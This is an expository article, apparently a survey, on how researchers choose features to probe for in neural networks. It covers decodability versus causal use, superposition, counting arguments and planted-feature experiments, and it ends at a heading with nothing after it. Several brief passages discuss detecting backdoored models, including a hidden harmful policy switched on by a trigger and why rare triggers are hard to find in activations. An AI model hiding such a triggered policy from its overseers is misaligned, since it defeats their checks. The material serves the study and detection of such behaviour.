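# Choosing What to Probe For When a Model's Features Are Unknown

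## What a probe tests and why the feature must be chosen first

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. For example, a probe might predict the tense of a sentence's main verb. If it succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the activity carries information about tense. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the earliest such studies, which examined vectors that represent single words, to 2015. Researchers have since probed translation systems, image classifiers and large language models, and some now train probes to detect refusals or implanted backdoors.

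A researcher has to choose a property before probing for it. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) chose ten for networks that turn a sentence into one vector, including sentence length, the depth of the parse tree, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether someone has swapped the order of two clauses. If a team tests its own model for all ten and finds eight, it can report that the model's internal activity carries those eight and that the tests did not detect the other two. But the model's behaviour may depend on an eleventh property, such as politeness, and the ten results provide no evidence for or against that. Conneau and colleagues considered their set reasonably representative but added that "we are not claiming that it is exhaustive".

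### The parts of a probing experiment

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers it produces at one layer for one input. A feature is a property of the input that the network may compute and represent in its activations. The candidate list is the set of features that researchers choose to test for in a study.

The simplest way for a network to represent a feature is as a direction: the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. On this picture an activation h(x) is roughly a sum,

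h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α its strength for the input x. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, judge this a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

The sum may have more terms than the layer has dimensions. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more that overlap slightly. In superposition, a layer uses such overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. If it holds, a researcher cannot list candidate features by checking neurons one at a time, because a single neuron helps represent many unrelated features.

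In Belinkov's notation, a model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, and f_l(x) is its activation at layer l. The researcher chooses a property z and assembles a probing dataset of inputs x labeled with z. The probe g then learns to map f_l(x) to a prediction ẑ, while f stays fixed. Belinkov writes the resulting score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where D_O is the data used to train f on its original task and D_P is the probing dataset. Because z enters only through the labels in D_P, a property without labels can't be scored. Training g doesn't use the model's output ŷ, so the score doesn't measure whether f uses z.

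A linear probe predicts the property from weighted sums of the activations, ẑ = softmax(W·f_l(x) + b), where training sets W and b and the softmax turns the sums into probabilities. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers in between. It can pick up information that the network encodes non-linearly, but it can also memorise its training examples or learn to compute the property itself. Belinkov describes a check, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, that trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low. The check guards against a g that is too powerful, but it doesn't help choose z.

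### One probe, from labelled sentences to a score

The tense task of Conneau and colleagues shows the whole procedure. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each one present or past, based on its main verb. They used 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the final test, with equal numbers of each tense. No main-verb form appeared in more than one of these sets, so the probe could not do well on the test by memorising that "walked" is past.

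They then fed every sentence to an encoder, in one case a recurrent network that had learned to translate English into French, and kept the vector that came out. A small non-linear classifier learned to predict the label from that vector alone. On the held-out test sentences it was right 89.5% of the time. That number means little without others beside it:

| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy on tense |
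|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess one class) | 50.0% |
| Which words the sentence contains | 77.7% |
| The average of ready-made word vectors | 89.1% |
| The same encoder with random, untrained weights | 89.2% |
| The encoder after training on translation | 89.5% |

Tense can be decoded clearly from the trained encoder, but almost exactly as well from an untrained one, because the untrained encoder also starts from pretrained word vectors that already carry tense. The parser's labels also contain errors. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that the parser had labelled 85% of them correctly.

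### Decodable features and used features

A feature is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network relies on it, and used if its representation affects the network's output. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature. Most older work on probing does not, and under this looser definition one can ask whether any given feature is decodable, used, or both.

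To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher needs an intervention: changing an activation on purpose to see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted from the activations the direction w that the probe had found. For a single direction the deletion is

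h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

They repeated the two steps until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

A probe could decode fine-grained part of speech (noun, past-tense verb and so on) with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. A probe could also tell whether a word began or ended a phrase, with 85.1% and 83.1% accuracy, but deleting that information left word prediction at just over 94%. Some of the drop for part of speech came from the size of the deletion. The procedure removed 585 directions from a vector of 768 numbers, and removing 585 random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, which is still far above 12.3%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by deletion, though six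 points are too few to be strong evidence.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the same split between what a probe can decode and what a network uses, in a task where the right answer is known in advance. They trained tiny two-layer networks to close nested brackets of many types. To choose the correct closing bracket, a network must find the most recently opened bracket that is still open. It does not strictly need the nesting depth, yet a probe could read depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the last open bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random position. However, further interventions indicated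 that the depth and distance directions do feed into the step that locates the bracket, so "not used" means only that this deletion, at this place, changed nothing. Barez and colleagues give the same caution more generally, because a network may hold a second copy of the information or reach its answer by another route.

A model can also use information that a probe recovers poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model that counts black shapes on a grid. They used activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. In one test, they took the middle-layer activation of a square from an image with two shapes and copied it onto the same square in an image with one. The square looked the same in both images, but the model's answer changed from one to two. Linear probes recovered the count poorly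 from middle-layer activations like this one. They recovered it more than 90% of the time from the last layers, where patching had no effect. The evidence comes from a single model and 20 pairs of images, but it is enough to show that a weak probe score does not rule out use.

Elazar and colleagues had assumed that if a probe performs at chance, the network cannot be using the information. This would follow if the probe could extract everything that later layers can, but a linear probe halfway through a network is not guaranteed to do so. Barez and colleagues say it is improper to infer from a probe's low accuracy that the information is absent.

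| | The network uses it | The network does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | Part of speech in BERT | Phrase boundaries in BERT |
| **Not decodable, or barely** | The count in the middle layers of the image model | Nothing to find |
| **Never tested** | Unknown | Unknown |

A probe can distinguish the top row from the middle row, within the limits of its power, but distinguishing the left column from the right takes an intervention. Neither method can identify the bottom row, because both require the researcher to choose a feature first. Amnesic probing begins by training a probe on labels for z, and activation patching needs a pair of inputs built to differ in a chosen respect. Readers of a published list of findings cannot tell a feature that nobody tested from one that the network does not have.

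Recent work on large language models still finds a difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its broader category was linearly decodable in all four models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions found only weakly affected which words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller component features and found that the components most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those that changed the model's answers.

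### Statements of the problem

In a section titled "Properties must be pre-defined", Belinkov argues that having to choose z in advance ties a study to existing annotated datasets, which are often in English and cover only certain properties. It also steers the researcher towards properties that already seem relevant to the model's task, which can bias the conclusions. He knew of one attempt to loosen this constraint, a 2020 method that still needs a given label but lets the probe form its own sub-categories while it learns to predict that label. Some of these sub-categories matched known distinctions, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were categories that common datasets do not annotate.

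Research on image models met the same obstacle. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, point out that network dissection, which matches single units to labelled parts of images, relies on a comprehensive set of concepts with pictures for each, which is hard to obtain. A later variant needed no labelled pictures and used the 20,000 most common English words as its concepts. That list is far longer but still limited to what a common English word can express. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use concepts that people have no words for, and note that most research stays with concepts people readily understand.

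Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, emphasise the work of defining a concept. A probe needs a rule that labels every input, and writing that rule requires a definition precise enough to produce good data. Probing can therefore find only concepts that the researcher was already looking for. They contrast probing with reverse engineering, in which researchers first break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. Discovery methods used for reverse engineering find candidate features in the activations without needing a label for each. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions.

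In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that supervised methods, including probes, need labels for every concept and cannot discover unknown features. But they recommended them when the concepts are clearly defined and known in advance, because with labelled data such methods often detect a concept better than sparse autoencoders do. Their example is a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the input switches on. Researchers who already knew what they wanted to detect built a linear probe from contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

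When the researcher does not know which features a network uses, an incomplete list of candidates can do two kinds of harm. The first is to miss a feature that the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the people holding them up for the camera. Few researchers listing candidate features for a fish classifier would think of fingers, so a study of fins, scales and eyes could be entirely correct and still miss the feature the model relied on. How serious the omission is depends on coverage, the share of a network's features, or of its behaviour, that the tested set accounts for.

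The other harm is that the features on the list can lead researchers to misdescribe the network. The tense probe scored 89.5%, which on its own would suggest that the encoder represents the tense of the main clause. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. Averaged word vectors, which keep no word order and so cannot show which clause is the main one, did nearly as well as the encoder. The encoder may represent little more than how often each tense occurs among the sentence's verbs, a property that was not among the ten. Conneau and colleagues could see this because they had run the word-vector baseline.

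## Can a candidate list be complete? The theoretical arguments

Conneau and colleagues could have added the share of verbs in each tense to their list as an eleventh property and trained another probe, but other properties would still have been missing. A complete list requires a principle that limits what has to go on it. Two possible principles do little to limit the list: that a layer encodes only some properties of its input, and that it has room for only as many features as it has dimensions.

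### Information: almost every property is encoded

Suppose a researcher decides to list only the properties that a layer encodes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that this excludes almost nothing. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and an activation R it is

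I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

The argument assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. Processing a sentence S cannot add information, so BERT's activations cannot carry more information about T than S does. But if every sentence has its own activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, and that step cannot add information either. So

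I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S),

and the two quantities are equal. This holds for the tense of the main verb, and equally for whether the number of letters in the sentence is prime. "Is z encoded?" has the same answer for every z that someone could work out from the text.

In 2020 the uniqueness of activations was a plausible but unproven assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at their last token (a word or piece of a word), provided the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. The proof also covers the random starting weights, so an untrained transformer carries as much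 information about tense as a trained one. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error from the activations at a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

Different activations can still be very close together. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart. A difference that small preserves the information mathematically, but a probe or a later layer may be unable to use it. Pimentel and colleagues accept a similar point, that BERT may make information easier to extract. They trained probes for part of speech in eleven languages, on BERT's activations and on ready-made word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations cannot contain less information than the word vectors, yet in six of the languages the estimated information was lower for BERT. They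 attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

So a probe score partly measures how easy a property is to extract, and researchers have tried to measure that directly. Belinkov describes a method from 2020 that counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe takes more bits, so the method could rank tense above a prime number of letters. However, it can rank only properties that someone has labelled, and being easy to extract doesn't prove that the model uses a property, as the phrase boundaries in BERT showed. A guarantee that all the information is present also doesn't reveal which variables a network divides it into, and in some game-playing and arithmetic networks those variables surprised the researchers.

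### Counting: how many labellings a linear probe can fit

Restricting the search to linear probes looks like a way to shorten the list. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property splits the activation space with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. For n inputs there are 2ⁿ ways to label each one yes or no. Thomas Cover's counting theorem, best known from a 1965 paper, gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate in d dimensions:

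L(n, d) = 2 · Σₖ₌₀..d C(n−1, k),

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing a hyperplane through a fixed point removes one degree of freedom, so L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1). Repeating this step gives the formula.

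For ten points in a plane the sum is 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and doubling it gives 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings. Adding dimensions raises the number quickly:

| Inputs (n) | Dimensions (d) | Possible labellings | Separable by a hyperplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 92 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,024 | 764 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

When n ≤ d + 1, the sum includes every k from 0 to n−1 and equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula gives 2ⁿ and every labelling is separable. If 769 of BERT's 768-dimensional activations are in general position, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labels on them, even random ones. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, identified two inputs per adjustable weight as the threshold at which a linear classifier can fit exactly half of all labellings. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights,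 counting the offset, so it reaches this threshold at 1,538 inputs.

Testing a probe on held-out sentences rules out random labels. A probe that fits random labels in training will be right about half the time on new sentences, because the training labels contain no information about the new ones. Cover also worked out how often separable training labels leave a new point ambiguous, meaning that some of the separating hyperplanes put it on one side and some on the other. For ten points in a plane, 20 of the 92 separable labellings leave an eleventh point ambiguous. In 768 dimensions, all of them do when there are 768 training inputs or fewer, but less than 1% do when there are 100,000, as in the tense task.

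But testing on held-out data still leaves a long list of candidates. For 100,000 inputs in 768 dimensions, about 2⁶⁵⁰⁰ labellings are separable, though these are a tiny fraction of all possible labellings. Each comes from a hyperplane that also assigns a label to every future input. If a researcher defined the property z as "falls on this side of the hyperplane", a linear probe could learn it from enough examples and pass any held-out test. Something close to tense may be one of these properties. Most of the others have no name, and the test doesn't help a researcher choose which to try first.

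Real activations are rarely in general position, which lowers the count. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the condition usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and derive counts that depend on the structure. If ten points in a plane all lie on one line, a hyperplane can separate only 20 labellings instead of 92. But the count is still too large for a candidate list to cover, since more than 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings could be separable even if the 100,000 activations spread over only 50 dimensions.

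### Capacity: more directions than dimensions

If each feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a list of 768 features could be complete for a layer with 768 dimensions. Superposition removes this limit by allowing the directions to overlap. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so 0 means perpendicular and 0.1 means about 84 degrees. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the standard result that, for any ε between 0 and 1, a d-dimensional space contains at least e^(cε²d) directions whose pairwise overlaps are at most ε, for some constant c.

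A short calculation gives a usable constant. Choose m vectors at random, with every coordinate either +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, and by a standard inequality it exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than m²e^(−dε²/2). When m is no larger than e^(dε²/4), that expected number is below one, so at least one choice of m vectors has no such pair. This guarantees roughly the following numbers of directions:

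| Dimensions | Overlap at most 0.1 | At most 0.2 | At most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 7 | 2,200 | 32 million |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |

These are lower bounds, and the one in the first cell is poor, since 768 dimensions already allow 768 perpendicular directions. Careful arrangements can fit in more directions than random ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes the most even arrangement, in which every pair overlaps by about 1/√d, and puts its maximum size at about d²/2 directions. For 768 dimensions, that is about 295,000 directions with overlaps near 0.036.

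The price is interference. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also looks slightly active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the superposition hypothesis, argues that a network can afford this if its features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a way to express the trade-off. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

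Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

which is 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others and smaller when others overlap it. Five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane have a capacity of 2/5 each. Their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The dimensions limit this total, but any number of features can share it. The review adds that capacity describes only the geometry and does not establish causal use.

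The number of features active at once is limited. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculated that superposed random codes carry at most about 0.5 bits per neuron, or 384 bits for 768 neurons. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes about 338 bits. On these figures, a layer of 768 neurons could represent any such selection, and the candidate list would have to cover all million features.

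A linear probe may also fail to read some of what superposition can store. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the claim that features lie along directions from the claim that a linear decoder can recover them, which researchers often merge. For m features with at most k active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough if the decoder can be non-linear. Linear decoding needs more dimensions, although the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer whose width falls between these two requirements could store features as directions that no linear probe can recover. These results don't show how many features a real model has, but they do mean that the number can't be inferred from a layer's width.

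### Interventions test candidates but do not propose them

Because so many features could be decodable, a researcher might want to list only those the model uses, but usually can't find them by intervention alone. Most interventions, such as amnesic probing and activation patching, need a candidate to begin with. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews how researchers locate a concept in a model before changing it. Some collect inputs related to the concept and others score the model's outputs for it, both of which require naming the concept first. The rest run an unsupervised discovery method on the activations and then try to name what it finds, so the intervention only tests features that the discovery method has proposed.

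Researchers can intervene without a candidate by pushing activations along random directions and watching the output. A change in the output shows that the push had an effect but does not identify the property behind it. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps any given feature direction by about 0.036, so the push moves many features slightly and isolates none. The result also depends on the inputs. If only a rare trigger activates a model's harmful policy, deleting the trigger's direction on ordinary prompts may change nothing.

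Barez and colleagues warn of second copies of a feature, which can hide it even from a researcher who intervenes in the right place. Suppose a network stores z in two locations, and a later layer acts as if z is present whenever either copy is. Deleting either copy alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests one location at a time would conclude that z is unused, even though it controls the output. To see the effect, the researcher must delete both copies together, which means testing combinations of locations, and 100 locations have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. It helps to also try writing z into one location on an input without z, which is enough to change the output. But if the later layer requires both locations to contain z, deleting one copy reveals the effect and writing z into one location misses it.

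### Where theory can supply the list

All these arguments concern a researcher who knows little about where the data came from. If the process that generates the data is known, it may be possible to calculate what a good predictor has to keep track of, and probe for that. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens, and the best it can do is maintain a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of each move that emits token x, then after seeing x the new belief is

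η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. At first the observer gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. Suppose it then sees a 1. This was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the 0. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so the next token must be 0.

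In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the theory predicts that the possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal. They recorded the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and used linear regression to map its 64 numbers to the calculated beliefs. The mapped points formed the fractal, which became clearer as training went on. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression was not simply reproducing the shape of the beliefs it was fitted to.

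The regression is an ordinary linear probe, but it is unusual for z to come from a calculation, and few researchers would have guessed a fractal. A second process, Random-Random-XOR, has 36 possible beliefs, and several of them give the same prediction for the next token but differ about later ones. The transformer represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. However, the full pattern appeared only when the team joined the activations of all layers, so a researcher who had exactly the right candidate but probed one layer at a time would have missed it.

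Even in this setting, the theory specifies the information that an optimal predictor needs but not the form it must take. A hand-built transformer solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that in transformers trained on Mess3, the activations between the attention step and the rest of the layer form a different fractal, one that does not match the predicted beliefs. Explaining this fractal required analyzing the architecture as well as the data, to work out how attention, which can only add weighted contributions from earlier tokens, approximates the belief update. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs to carry out its updates, so their result shows only that the beliefs can be decoded.

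Natural language is much harder. The experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues note that any source of text can be written as a hidden Markov model if the model may have infinitely many states. That makes the theory general, but nobody can write down such a model for English or calculate its beliefs. The beliefs would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet predict what information would be lost. Even a full map of the beliefs would not be a list of features, because one belief may involve several features and one feature may be part of many beliefs.

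### Whether there is one correct set of features

A list can be complete only if there is a fact about what belongs on it, and researchers disagree about what a feature is. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) sets out several families of definitions. One, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. Checking this would require a larger network that may not exist. Another identifies features with directions in activation space, and unless something restricts which directions count, every unnamed hyperplane in the counting argument qualifies.

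Requiring that the network use the feature narrows the list of candidates but raises the question of what the network uses it for. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses criteria that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, under which activations represent a property only relative to a particular task. A list that is complete for translation might then be incomplete for summarising. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it much less general, and prefers an account that doesn't depend on the task.

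Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case for a single correct set. They assume that activations are sums of feature directions, that at most K of M features are active at once, that the features can be recovered from the activations, and that inputs exist for every combination of K features. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe the activations exactly with fewer than K entries per input, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs. For example, a dictionary with a single entry for "tree beside a pavement" would need a second entry to subtract the pavement when describing a tree alone.

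The uniqueness proof relies on strong assumptions. It does not apply if some combinations of features never occur, as when "dog" never appears without "animal". Peng and colleagues say that such a striking conclusion could count as evidence against its premises, since sparse autoencoders learn different features from one training run to the next. They tested the theory on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries. That is more stability than many researchers expected, but it does not show that the models use the features.

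Even if the theory is right, it doesn't provide a way to tell when a list is complete. The total M is unknown, and the theory predicts that larger dictionaries recover features roughly in order of how common they are in the data. Rare features, such as a trigger that switches on a hidden policy, would appear last.

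## Experiments with planted features: what standard analyses overlook

Researchers who plant features in a network have a complete list to check an analysis against. They choose a few properties of the input, train the network until it reports all of them correctly, and then analyze its activations as if they did not know what it had learned. If the analysis misses a planted feature, they know it has failed.

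Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ran experiments with planted features on simple networks, transformers and image models. In nearly all of these models, some features took up far more of the activations than others that the model computed equally well.

### Two features with equal roles

In the basic experiment, each input is a list of 32 zeros and ones (an appendix gives the length as 64). The network has to report two features:

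f_easy = x₁

f_hard = (x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of a single input. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are 1. Changing any one of the four flips the hard feature, and knowing three of them doesn't help predict it. The remaining inputs are random noise that the network must learn to ignore.

The network has four hidden layers and one output for each of the two features. Each output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer. The two features therefore play the same role from that layer on. They are also statistically independent, which avoids the problem of correlated labels, where a probe for one feature succeeds by detecting another. By the end of training, the network's outputs were correct for both features on every held-out input.

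Lampinen and colleagues then measured how strongly the penultimate layer represented each feature. Let φ(I) be the activation for an input I, minus the average activation over all inputs. A linear regression finds the weights W that best predict φ(I) from the feature's value f(I). The variance explained by the feature is

R² = 1 − E‖φ(I) − W f(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²,

where E is the average over held-out inputs. This is the reverse of a probe, because it predicts the activations from the feature. A score of 1 would mean that the feature determines the whole activation. A feature with a score close to 0 can still be perfectly decodable, as long as it shifts the activations by a small but consistent amount.

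In *Representation biases*, a follow-up that discusses what the results mean for neuroscience, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. For a feature present half the time, the variance explained is proportional to the squared distance between the average activation with the feature and the average without it. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means the hard feature moves the activations about a third as far as the easy one.

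### What standard analyses show

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two components to get an idea of what a layer represents. For the planted network, this plot shows separate clusters for the two values of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each. Anyone who saw just this plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

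The hard feature appeared in the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two, three and four easy features, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. In a network that computes hundreds of simple features, a complex one could appear in a component far beyond those a researcher would plot. t-SNE, a non-linear method for plotting activations in two dimensions, did better with one easy feature, but with four, the hard feature was difficult to spot in its plots too.

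Simplifying the network had a similar effect. With only the top two components of the activations kept, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, where it remained until at least four components were kept. Inspecting single units would not have helped much either, because most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

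The network does use the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This flipped the network's answer for the hard feature on every test input. Its answers for the easy feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the easy one, as the distances between the averages would suggest.

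### Why the easy feature dominates

One possible cause of this gap in variance is learning order. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature accounted for more of the variance at first, but the easy one soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller than when networks learned both features from the start, but it did not close.

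Another possible cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps differ, and no linear map turns one set into the other. The intermediate steps of a hard feature may therefore account for variance that a regression on the finished feature does not capture.

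To count the variance from intermediate steps, the researchers gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four hard inputs its own label and measured the variance explained by all 16 labels together. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these labels, so the measure includes every intermediate step that uses only those inputs.

| Training | Variance explained by the hard feature | Variance explained by all patterns of its inputs |
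|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Far below the easy feature | Still well below |
| Hard feature first | Below, by a smaller margin | About equal, sometimes slightly above |

The gap closed only when the researchers both changed the training order and counted all the patterns. Someone studying a finished network with unknown features can't take either step, because the first requires retraining the network and the second requires knowing which inputs the features depend on.

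A researcher who knows exactly what a network computes may still be unable to determine how it does so. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks on known logic gates and found many interpretations that fitted each network. The number fell as the networks learned more gates at once, up to four, with no clear decline beyond that.

How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on features present in 50% of the data and equally difficult ones present in 10%. The networks learned all of them, but the rare features explained less variance. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If a feature is present in a share p of the inputs and shifts the activations by a fixed distance, the variance it explains is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. A trigger that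 appears in one input in 10,000 would explain almost no variance on ordinary data, even if it moved the activations a long way when it appeared.

### Transformers and image models

The larger architectures also showed strong biases, but not always towards the simplest feature. The transformers had an encoder to process the input and a decoder to produce the answers one after another. The image models had to output the colour, texture and shape of an object.

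| Network and task | Layer | Feature that explained the most variance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, nested brackets | End of encoder | Maximum nesting depth |
| Transformer, nested brackets | End of decoder | Type of the first bracket, the simplest feature |
| Transformer, English sentences | End of encoder | Sentence structure |
| Transformer, English sentences | End of decoder | Which nouns the sentence contained |
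| Convolutional network, images | Final pooling layer | Colour, the easiest feature |
| ResNet, same images | Final pooling layer | Shape, the hardest feature |

On another task with strings of letters, the transformer's decoder favoured simple features and those it had to output early in its answer. With English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance than features with two values, such as whether that noun was plural.

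The clearest exception is the ResNet, a convolutional network with extra connections that carry information past some of its layers. It learned colour first and shape last, yet shape explained the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues put three objects in each image and reduced the answers to two classes, the ResNet favoured colour and texture. Training settings can also reverse the bias. With moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, and certain optimizers such as Adam, the simple networks slightly favoured the hard feature, but only at the very end of training. Dropout made little difference to the transformers.

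Because of these exceptions, researchers need to know which features the bias favours in their own network before they can correct for it. If it always favoured simple features, they could just look for complex ones in the low-variance directions.

### When networks look alike but compute different things

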